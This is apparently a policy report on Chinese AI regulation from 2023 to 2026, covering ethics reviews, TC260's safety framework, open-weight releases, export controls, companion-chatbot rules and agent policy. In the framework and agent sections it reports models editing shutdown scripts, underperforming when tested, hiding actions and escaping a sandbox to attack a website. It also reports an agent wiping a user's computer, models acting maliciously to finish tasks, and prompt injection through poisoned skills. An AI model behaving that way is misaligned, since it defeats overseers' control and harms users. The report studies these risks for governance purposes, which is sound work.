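2. models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

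The second item applies the public-opinion test to research, so developing a consumer chatbot could require an expert review. But the 2023 rules waive that review where another approval process already checks ethics, and a similar waiver might exempt a chatbot that goes through the CAC. An autonomous surgical robot would fall under the third item. A general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge of biology would not clearly fall under any of the items.

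Under the 2023 rules, a committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, send it back for another review or reject it with reasons. For projects on the list, it must base its decision on the experts' opinion. A rejected project may not go ahead, though the applicant can appeal in writing to the committee. If researchers break the ethics rules, the Science and Technology Progress Law lets officials order a correction, end the project, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can publicise the breach and bar those responsible from publicly funded research for a time. These sanctions could badly hurt a university laboratory, but a company that pays for its own research and has not yet earned anything from the project has much less to lose.

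The measures nonetheless cover a stage that the generative AI measures do not, since a company must review its project even if it never offers the model to the public. The main doubt is whether the reviews will be independent, because a company's own committee, or a service centre it has chosen, judges the project. The final text does bar a centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same activity (Article 11). CAICT and another state institute plan standards on risk assessment, procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT may also open a service centre, which would then review projects under standards CAICT had helped to write.

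## Severe risks and open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official document on dangers that the ethics reviews may miss, such as a model's knowledge of biological weapons. TC260 has published three versions of it since 2024. The framework is not legally binding and ranks below even a recommended standard. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into standards much faster.

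### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 releases each version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, during an annual week of cybersecurity events. It wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the model, its training data and the computers it runs on. Application risks come from how people use or misuse it. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* puts the risks in version 1.0 under the same three headings.

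| Version | Released | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Brief mentions of weapons knowledge and of AI that escapes human control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A principle on preventing loss of control; more on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge; the risks of open-weight models; a method for grading risks |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Reports of models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; cyberattacks that AI agents start by themselves; a warning about self-improving AI |

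The 2025 version acknowledges that models pick up knowledge in training that could help someone build a weapon. Extremists might also get such knowledge from a model that looks up documents as it answers. TC260 proposes keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and says that people should make the final decision at critical stages. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website.

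TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a current problem as well as a future one, and lists incidents that the industry has reported. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and edited or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems, which is probably a reference to the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. Because TC260 took these cases from other people's reports, the list shows what Chinese experts take seriously but is little evidence of how Chinese models behave.

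Version 3.0 also has a separate category for AI's effects on cybersecurity. Attackers can now launch complex attacks with instructions in plain language, while defences that rely on fixed rules fall behind. An agent might also attack a system on its own initiative to help it finish a legitimate task. TC260 writes in the preface that AI shows signs of speeding up its own development, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of that development go beyond what they can foresee and control. An appendix covers how to manage the risks of AI agents.

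The method grades a system on three factors, which are the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. Systems with higher grades should have stronger safeguards. A model that helps run a power grid would rank above the same model in a shopping app with as many users. TC260 wants the regulators of each sector to adapt the method, and ten days after releasing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Because two of the three factors concern use, the method fits deployed products better than a powerful model that a laboratory keeps in-house, which has few users and no public setting. Such a model would get a high grade only if its intelligence counted for a lot.

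Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. The standards on labelling AI content were among the first to take effect, which fits the government's older priorities. A later standard on emergencies covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and ranks incidents at four levels. According to AI Safety in China, the standard does not explicitly address the severe risks in the framework, though it treats a chatbot that shares hacking techniques as a content incident.

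Testing has moved somewhat faster. In February 2026 the MIIT's research institute, CAICT, expanded its safety benchmark to cover self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. No rule requires companies to take the test.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance that CAICT helps lead. They promised to set up risk management teams, test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them, and be open about what the models can do. Regulators cannot fine companies for breaking these promises, which resemble those Western laboratories made in the previous two years.

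The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris. It represents China in talks with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but it is a network of existing institutions, not a government testing agency. The strongest tester is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds its own models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, and no evidence that its results automatically affect the CAC's approval.

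The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also one of the few Chinese developers with a published policy on severe risks, which it wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. The policy covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

Commercial laboratories have shown less interest. Graylin's contacts at the conference said that the leading ones generally treat safety as complying with government rules, which they already find a burden. Several argued that American limits on chip sales leave them too little computing power for safety tests. That may be partly true, but companies that want the limits lifted have a reason to say so, and each laboratory decides how to divide the computing power it has.

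### Concordia AI's Risk Monitor

Few companies publish results on severe risks, so outside tests matter more. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor runs benchmark tests on leading models from Chinese and Western developers in the areas of cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area it measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two measures into a risk index. A model with strong capabilities and weak safeguards gets the worst score, while a less capable model can score fairly well even without good safeguards.

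According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety in the area of loss of control stagnated. Misuse safeguards mainly involve refusing harmful requests, such as for help with a nerve agent. Loss-of-control tests examine the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives the people who supervise it. A plausible reason for the difference is that companies know how to train a model to refuse. In China they already have to do so for the CAC's political questions, so extending the training to weapons is a small step. A tendency to deceive is harder to find and to train away.

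In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from new tests, because Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform the month before. But an increase fits what developers themselves reported that summer, especially about hacking.

An earlier CAICT test of models that write code also found weak safeguards. Most of the models could not adequately prevent misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

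### Z.ai and Moonshot hold back

In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing laboratory formerly called Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had deliberately trained it on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a real flaw into a working attack, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two.

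During the delay, Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security companies access under controlled conditions. It argued that defenders would gain most from the release, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Its argument has some support, since Hugging Face used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the OpenAI break-in after American models had refused to help. But Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once they had the weights. By 22 October anyone could download them, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

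Moonshot, another Beijing laboratory, instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet built, according to AKE's *China* (2026).

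Moonshot's method suits open weights better in one respect. Users can strip safeguards from a downloaded model, and a delay ends after two weeks, but a skill that a model never learned is missing from every copy. Anyone who wanted that skill would have to train the model to do it. However, even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored 33%. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which no laboratory wants to remove.

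No Chinese rule required either company to do any of this. Both chose measures that placed little burden on them and eventually published the weights.

### What the export controls mean for open weights

Version 2.0 of the framework warned that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but find the proposed remedy, stronger assessment, unsatisfying. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit the models.

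Officials have strong reasons to tolerate the risks. Open models widen the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Publishing weights also helps laboratories attract investors and talent. It helps companies that are short of chips because they struggle to serve many users while training the next model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*.

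In July 2026, however, the commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls on both closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a plan to give weaker models simple licences and monitor the strongest closely. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also considered making leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law. At the Shanghai conference that month, laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their weights.

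The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that the test is whether a restricted technology itself moves abroad.

| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
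|---|---|
| Export technology with which AI generates and alters malicious code | Ban |
| Export a large model trained on "core data" | Ban |
| Export a model trained on "important data", of any size | Licence |
| Export technology for finding security flaws with AI | Licence |
| Publish a restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
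| Run it on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Sell foreigners access through an API, app or website | No control |
| Share technology that is already public | No control |

The rows on core and important data follow ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), which summarises a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

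Suppose Z.ai finished a successor to GLM-5.3 and the final catalogue classed its ability to find flaws as restricted. Z.ai could sell foreigners access to the model without a licence, but would need one to install it at a foreign bank. It could publish the weights under an automatic licence, after which anyone could share them freely, because the controls do not apply to public technology. According to the ministry's spokesperson, an automatic licence would come almost as soon as the company applied. Officials would therefore learn of a release before it happened, but would have little time to test the model.

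The line between the ban and the licence may be harder to draw. Finding a flaw and writing the code that exploits it are closely related skills, and GLM-5.3 did well in tests of both. The ministries say they have set technical criteria for most of the listed technologies, which may settle some cases. If officials read the ban broadly, it could stop the release of a strong general model. Concordia AI thinks the controls do not threaten open-weight release overall, and the special treatment of open source supports that view.

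The scheme's registration requirement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take it over, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Within a week, according to the post by the broadcaster's account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models as open source and license them overseas. The public comment period on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

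These are export rules, so they do not apply to use of the same technology inside China. The catalogue would not restrict a company there from building an AI system that writes malicious code and letting others in the country use it, though using it to attack someone would be a crime.

### How worried officials are

In his speech opening the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but was speaking about future technologies in general.

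The specialists read the speech differently. Arcesati doubted that it expressed the usual concern of Western safety researchers, that models could have goals of their own. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a shift in posture, because Xi gave AI's risks a prominent place, whereas leaders had usually added a line about them at the end. She attributed the shift to Chinese models now being close to the best in the world, which makes the dangers seem less remote and means China has to address them if it claims leadership. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

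Two visitors to the same conference disagreed more sharply. Graylin reported that regulators still mean security and control of information when they talk about safety, that they pay little attention to weapons misuse, and that laboratories give loss of control very little priority. Triolo, writing in the same publication, found that thinking had changed a great deal since 2025 and that Chinese experts no longer argue over whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

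Graylin and Triolo disagree largely because they described different people. Graylin relied on people close to the regulators and on company staff, while Triolo wrote mostly about research institutes and testers. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Both accounts can therefore be accurate, with the experts ahead of the officials who write binding rules. Consistent with this, CAICT accepted in a report from before the speech that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

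Official language has changed since July. Concordia AI reported in early September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. TC260 then published version 3.0, and the commerce ministry gave keeping AI under human control as one reason for its export draft. Some of this may be meant for Washington, since in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But China would hardly need a registration duty for its own companies if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

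Official concern has produced law on cybersecurity but not on biological weapons or loss of control, perhaps because cybersecurity is an old priority of the Chinese state and the new models threaten the state's own networks. No binding rule requires Chinese developers to test whether a model would help build a biological weapon or resist being switched off, either before releasing it or while using it in-house. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release.

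## AI companions and human-like services, 2025 to 2026

Chinese regulators have moved faster on emotional dependence on chatbots than on biological weapons or loss of control. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on chatbots that foster such dependence, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services (the companion measures). The measures took effect on 15 July and cover chatbots that act as a friend, lover or relative over a long period.

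The government had encouraged such products. The 2017 plan called for smart assistants capable of emotional interaction, and a 2025 State Council opinion called for faster development of companion apps (Dong and Wang, 2026). In June 2025, however, Chinese media reported that a chat app had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversation and self-harm (National Business Daily, 2026). Shanghai's internet regulator also summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, over content involving minors.

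The earlier rules were poorly suited to this problem because they mostly deal with single pieces of content. Chen Zihan argued in Legal Daily that each message can be lawful while the messages together amount to emotional manipulation. For example, a content filter would not block "I missed you today", even if an AI companion sent it to a lonely user every evening for a year.

### From the December draft to the April text

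The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Some English commentary, such as the Carnegie Endowment's analysis (2026), describes this draft, which differs from the final text on most of the important points. The right-hand column follows the full translation by City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm.

| Point | December draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people | Only "continuous" emotional interaction, with a list of exempt services |
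| User speaks of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation; company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Company takes "necessary measures", such as offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship at any age under 18 | No virtual partners or relatives under 18; guardian must consent to other companion services under 14 |
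| Older people | No imitation of a user's relatives | Ban dropped; company must give guidance and risk warnings |
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder to watch the time, in the chat or as a pop-up, every two hours |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fine | None of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people's life or health suffers |

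The Carnegie Endowment expected the burden of the rules to depend on their scope. Under the draft, a general assistant that consoled a student after a failed exam might have been regulated. The final text exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuous emotional interaction. Because that condition concerns how a product behaves, a language tutor that remembers a pupil's family troubles and asks about them every day could still be covered. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that it is unclear how much interaction counts, partly because people understand "emotion" differently.

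The change to the crisis duty removed an expensive requirement, since a large app would have needed trained staff at all hours to take over conversations. AI Safety in China had expected the CAC to drop requirements that were hard to meet at scale. The new wording leaves much to the company's discretion, and it is unclear whether a hotline number given by the chatbot itself would be enough help.

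The final text goes further than the draft in two respects, though. The draft required companies to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details only from minors and older people, but companies must now ask users in general. They must also intervene and call the contact when a user is suffering a major financial loss, which could help victims of fraud. These changes reduce users' privacy. If an adult confides a suicidal plan to an AI lover, for example, the company may tell a family member.

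AI Safety in China describes child protection as notably stronger than in the draft. This is true of virtual partners and relatives, which the draft allowed with a parent's approval and which are now illegal for anyone under 18. But a sixteen-year-old no longer needs a parent's consent to use other companions, and the text doesn't make clear whether a virtual best friend is one of the banned "intimate relationships". The newsletter also reports several modes for different age groups, but Article 14 requires a single minors' mode, with guardian controls that suit children of different ages.

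### What a provider owes

Article 22 requires providers to carry out their own security assessment when they launch a companion service, however few users it has, and send the report to the provincial CAC office. They must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, if it may endanger national security or the public interest, or if the authorities ask.

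This assessment is required whether or not a service has public-opinion attributes, unlike the one for generative AI. The company has to examine how it recognises and handles users in extreme distress, how long people use the service, how old they are, and how it protects children and older people. The measures do not require the company to wait for the CAC's approval, but app stores must check the assessment and the algorithm filing, so a company without them may be unable to distribute its app. The provincial office reviews the reports every year.

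Once the service is running, the company must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, not a person. If it notices signs of excessive dependence, it must repeat this in a pop-up or something equally prominent. Users must be able to leave easily. When someone asks to stop by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must end promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A companion that answers "goodbye" with a plea to stay would probably breach Article 19.

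Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of real life. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must also identify minors by "effective measures" that respect privacy, but the text does not specify a method. Xue interprets this to mean that even after a user passes an age check at registration, the provider has to check again if the "adult" user behaves like a child.

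Two of the bans in Article 8 affect the business model of companion services. A provider may not flatter users excessively and induce dependence or addiction in a way that harms their real relationships. It also may not use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. Article 10 adds that a service may not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. These standards are hard to apply because users tend to become somewhat attached to a companion that pleases them. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua in July that officials still needed to work out more detailed supervision and supporting standards.

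If no statute covers a breach, officials can warn the company, order it to correct the problem and stop it from registering new accounts. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service and fine the company. As with chatbots, a large company has more reason to fear suspension than the fine.

Dong and Wang criticise the measures for defining vulnerable users by age alone, and want the rules to take mental condition into account. An adult with severe depression gets no special protection until the company notices extreme emotion or a stated intention to self-harm. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The measures don't clearly define the role of a company that only supplies the model behind someone else's companion app.

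### The closures of July 2026

Large platforms withdrew before the rules took effect. Tencent closed the "agent" feature of its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June, after taking down popular characters such as Xiangliu from the television drama *Lost You Forever*. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that the agent features of Doubao and Qwen would close by 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba disabled Qwen's human-like and user-made characters first, on 10 July.

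English-language reports, including *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) and *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), called the products AI agents. The term is misleading here because the Chinese word *zhinengti* covers both characters with a name, a personality and a way of speaking and software that carries out tasks. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) explains that the closed features were personas for role-play, language practice and writing, distinct from agents that shop, make bookings or automate work. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that the personas were risky under the new measures because they combined long-term memory with a fixed role. Separate policy documents cover agents that act for a user.

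The companies also removed personas that the measures would have exempted. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) found that the closures included tool-like characters with no emotional role, and Qwen and Yuanbao did not say whether these would return. Removing everything was an easier way to avoid mistakes than sorting millions of users' creations into emotional and non-emotional ones.

Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason and did not mention the law, but the timing makes the law a much better explanation. Xue blamed the cost of compliance and the vague scope, and a content-safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies had closed the features because they had not completed the new assessments. Commercial reasons may also have played a part. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Ma and Zhang that companies were cutting investment in products with little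 commercial prospect.

But ByteDance remains in the business. Doubao's closure notice directed users to Maoxiang, the group's role-play app, where they could create new characters. A compliance researcher described this as isolating the risk, since ByteDance's main assistant would keep running if regulators suspended Maoxiang. Another companion company told the newspaper that it planned no major changes. So AI companionship continues in China, but the measures pushed it out of the most widely used assistants and towards specialised apps.

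Users protested the loss of their characters and chat histories. Ma and Zhang reported that some on Weibo cited lasting companionship, while others saw a sensible business decision. In September Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) described people who felt an "emotional void". Beijing News (2026) counted 344 complaints about "agents" on a consumer platform by 15 July, though some were ordinary billing disputes. One came from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a companion before the app's compliance changes removed its romantic side.

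This grief suggests that some users had become as dependent as the CAC feared, and that ending the relationship suddenly can itself do harm. Article 20 requires a company to give notice before it closes a service but sets no minimum period. Doubao gave twelve days' notice and let users view and save their data until 15 October. Qwen told users to save what they wanted before the closure. No provision requires a company to phase out a companion gradually or to let its user move the character to another app.

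### California, New York and the European Union

The companion measures are the first national rules of their kind, though they are often called the first anywhere. New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. The EU has no law on companions, but the AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025.

| | China | California | New York | EU AI Act |
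|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | Always, and again at signs of dependence | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start of use, at most once a day | Unless it is obvious |
| Reminders during use | Every two hours, to watch the time | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break | Every three hours, that it is not human | None |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and call a contact | Protocol that refers users to crisis services | Protocol that refers users to crisis services | No specific duty |
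| Romantic role-play with minors | Banned | Limits on sexually explicit material only | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Design that fosters dependence | Banned if it harms real relationships | No ban | No ban | Banned if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
| Sanction | 200,000 yuan; closure | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

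The two American laws mostly require warnings and referrals rather than changes to product design. An early version of the California bill would have stopped companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. The California law, as passed in October 2025, imposes extra duties toward users the operator knows are minors, so a company that never asks users' ages may have fewer duties to a child than one that does. Southern Metropolis Daily, however, describes the law as requiring age verification.

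California's definition of a companion chatbot covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for business tools, some games and simple voice assistants. A general assistant could meet that test even if its maker never marketed it as a companion. China's definition depends on the service a company provides, so it is easier to argue that a general assistant falls outside it.

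Americans also rely on lawsuits. The mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot sued the company in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, American legislators will have more room to regulate companions than they have to regulate news feeds.

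Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For manipulative or deceptive techniques, the distortion must come from impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The company need not have intended the distortion. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include companion apps that make users emotionally dependent among their examples.

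If an app urged a lonely pensioner to spend her savings on gifts for her virtual husband, the Chinese ban on inducing unreasonable decisions and the European ban would probably both apply, but the maximum European fine is more than a thousand times larger. If the app only kept her talking for six hours a night until she stopped seeing her friends, the case would be easier to make in China, because Article 8 of the Chinese rules explicitly covers harm to real relationships. A European regulator would have to show that the app materially distorted her behaviour and that the harm was significant.

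In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, an American companion app, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check their ages. The fine, imposed under data protection law, is Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app so far.

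## AI agents, 2025 to 2026

China has no binding rule specifically for AI agents that book, pay, send and delete on a user's behalf, though it does have one for chat personas like those Doubao and Qwen closed in July 2026. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued a policy document, the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents (the 2026 agent opinions). Official warnings preceded it, and technical standards and industry pacts accompanied or followed it.

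### Harm by action

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone to buy a train ticket to Nanjing for under 300 yuan. The assistant opens a travel app, picks a train, enters her identity number and pays through a third company's payment app. It could buy three tickets or enter her details on a fake website even if everything it wrote to her was lawful. A content filter would not prevent these errors, and deleting the conversation would not recover her money.

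According to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, China's earlier AI rules focused on content, algorithms and data and gave little guidance on agents. For example, none of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard for testing public chatbots concerns what a model does with a tool. A company could pass the test with a chatbot and then connect the same model to users' payment accounts. It would have to retest the model after an important update, but for the same 31 risks.

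Responsibility is also harder to assign. A chatbot's answer usually has one provider, while booking a train ticket through an agent can involve the phone maker, the company behind the assistant, the supplier of its model, the travel app and the payment service. Each sees only part of the transaction. The travel app, for instance, may not be able to tell whether a person or a program made the booking.

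Attackers can also hide instructions in the web pages, emails and software output that an agent reads as text, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection. Wei Tao, chief security officer of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, told a computing conference in October 2026 that agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead. Wei added that people instruct agents in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to define exactly what an agent may do, China Youth Daily reported.

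At the same conference, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that a student had clearly instructed an agent to reproduce a security flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for risky experiments. The agent instead tried the flaw on the student's work computer and wiped all its data. This is one anecdote, and a badly built sandbox may explain it as well as an agent that failed to follow its instructions.

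AI Safety in China summarises a Chinese laboratory study that put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The researchers built these dilemmas on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it suggests that many agents put the task before the rules when the two conflict. In another study, attackers hid malicious code in the "skills", or add-on packages, that coding agents install. These attacks succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for cruder ones, because the instructions that came with the code looked like part of a normal job.

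### Phone assistants and OpenClaw

In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE began selling a phone whose Doubao assistant could read the screen and operate other companies' apps for the user. Within days users reported that WeChat was logging them out, and other large apps restricted the assistant too. ByteDance then limited what the assistant could do in WeChat, financial apps and some games.

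The quarrel was partly commercial, since apps lose the chance to show users advertisements when a program operates them. It also raised the legal question of whose consent an assistant needs, which had not come up under the content rules. The phone's owner had agreed to let the assistant act, but the apps had not. Reading a message on such a phone also exposes what a friend wrote, without the friend's consent.

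The second product, OpenClaw, had no large company behind it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the open-source agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, receives instructions through a chat app and uses whichever AI model the user connects to it. It can read files, run commands and install skills that strangers have written. Early in 2026 it became a craze in China, where users called running the agent "raising a lobster", after its logo.

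In February, the MIIT's vulnerability platform warned that carelessly configured copies of OpenClaw were open to attack, and the national computer emergency team issued its own warning in March. They mostly advised users to keep the program off the open internet, limit its permissions and install skills only from trusted sources. Some state agencies and banks reportedly told staff not to install it on office machines. AI Safety in China fairly calls the warnings ad hoc, since they created no new legal duties. The measures on generative AI were of little help, because when a person runs OpenClaw at home, the agent has no provider. The supplier of the underlying model may have filed that model, but does not control what the agent does with the model's output.

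In May, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named phone assistants, "intelligent stewards" on users' devices and cloud-based agents as the products then spreading fastest. The official said their autonomy and wide permissions created risks of private information leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

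### The 2026 agent opinions

The three agencies define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Because the definition is based on ability, it covers both a travel assistant and a program that schedules machine tools, whether or not they meet the public-opinion test.

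Most of the document promotes agents. Of its 38 points, 19 describe uses the government wants, from pest diagnosis on farms to help with court paperwork, and ten deal with security and governance. This emphasis follows from the State Council's August 2025 target for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

The central idea on safety, in point 6, is to sort decisions by who may make them:

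| Class of decision | Who decides | How it might apply to the train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved to the user | Only the user | Giving the assistant access to a bank account |
| Needing authorisation | The agent, once the user has agreed | Paying for the chosen ticket |
| Left to the agent | The agent | Comparing trains and prices |

The agencies give no examples, so those in the last column are only illustrations. The agencies also don't say whether a payment belongs in the first class or the second, or whether a user can authorise a hundred payments with one click. In all three classes, the user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and has the final say over its decisions, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

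Users can easily have the final say over a purchase that waits for them to tap to confirm. The final say means much less when an agent does something irreversible within seconds, as with the student's files. The opinions do not specify whether the agent must pause before such an act. In point 7, the agencies propose building rules and guardrails into agents and exploring blockchain and similar technology for keeping verifiable, traceable records of what agents do in key uses. A good record would show that the assistant paid for three tickets and which instruction led to the payment. It would help the woman get her money back but would not have stopped the payment.

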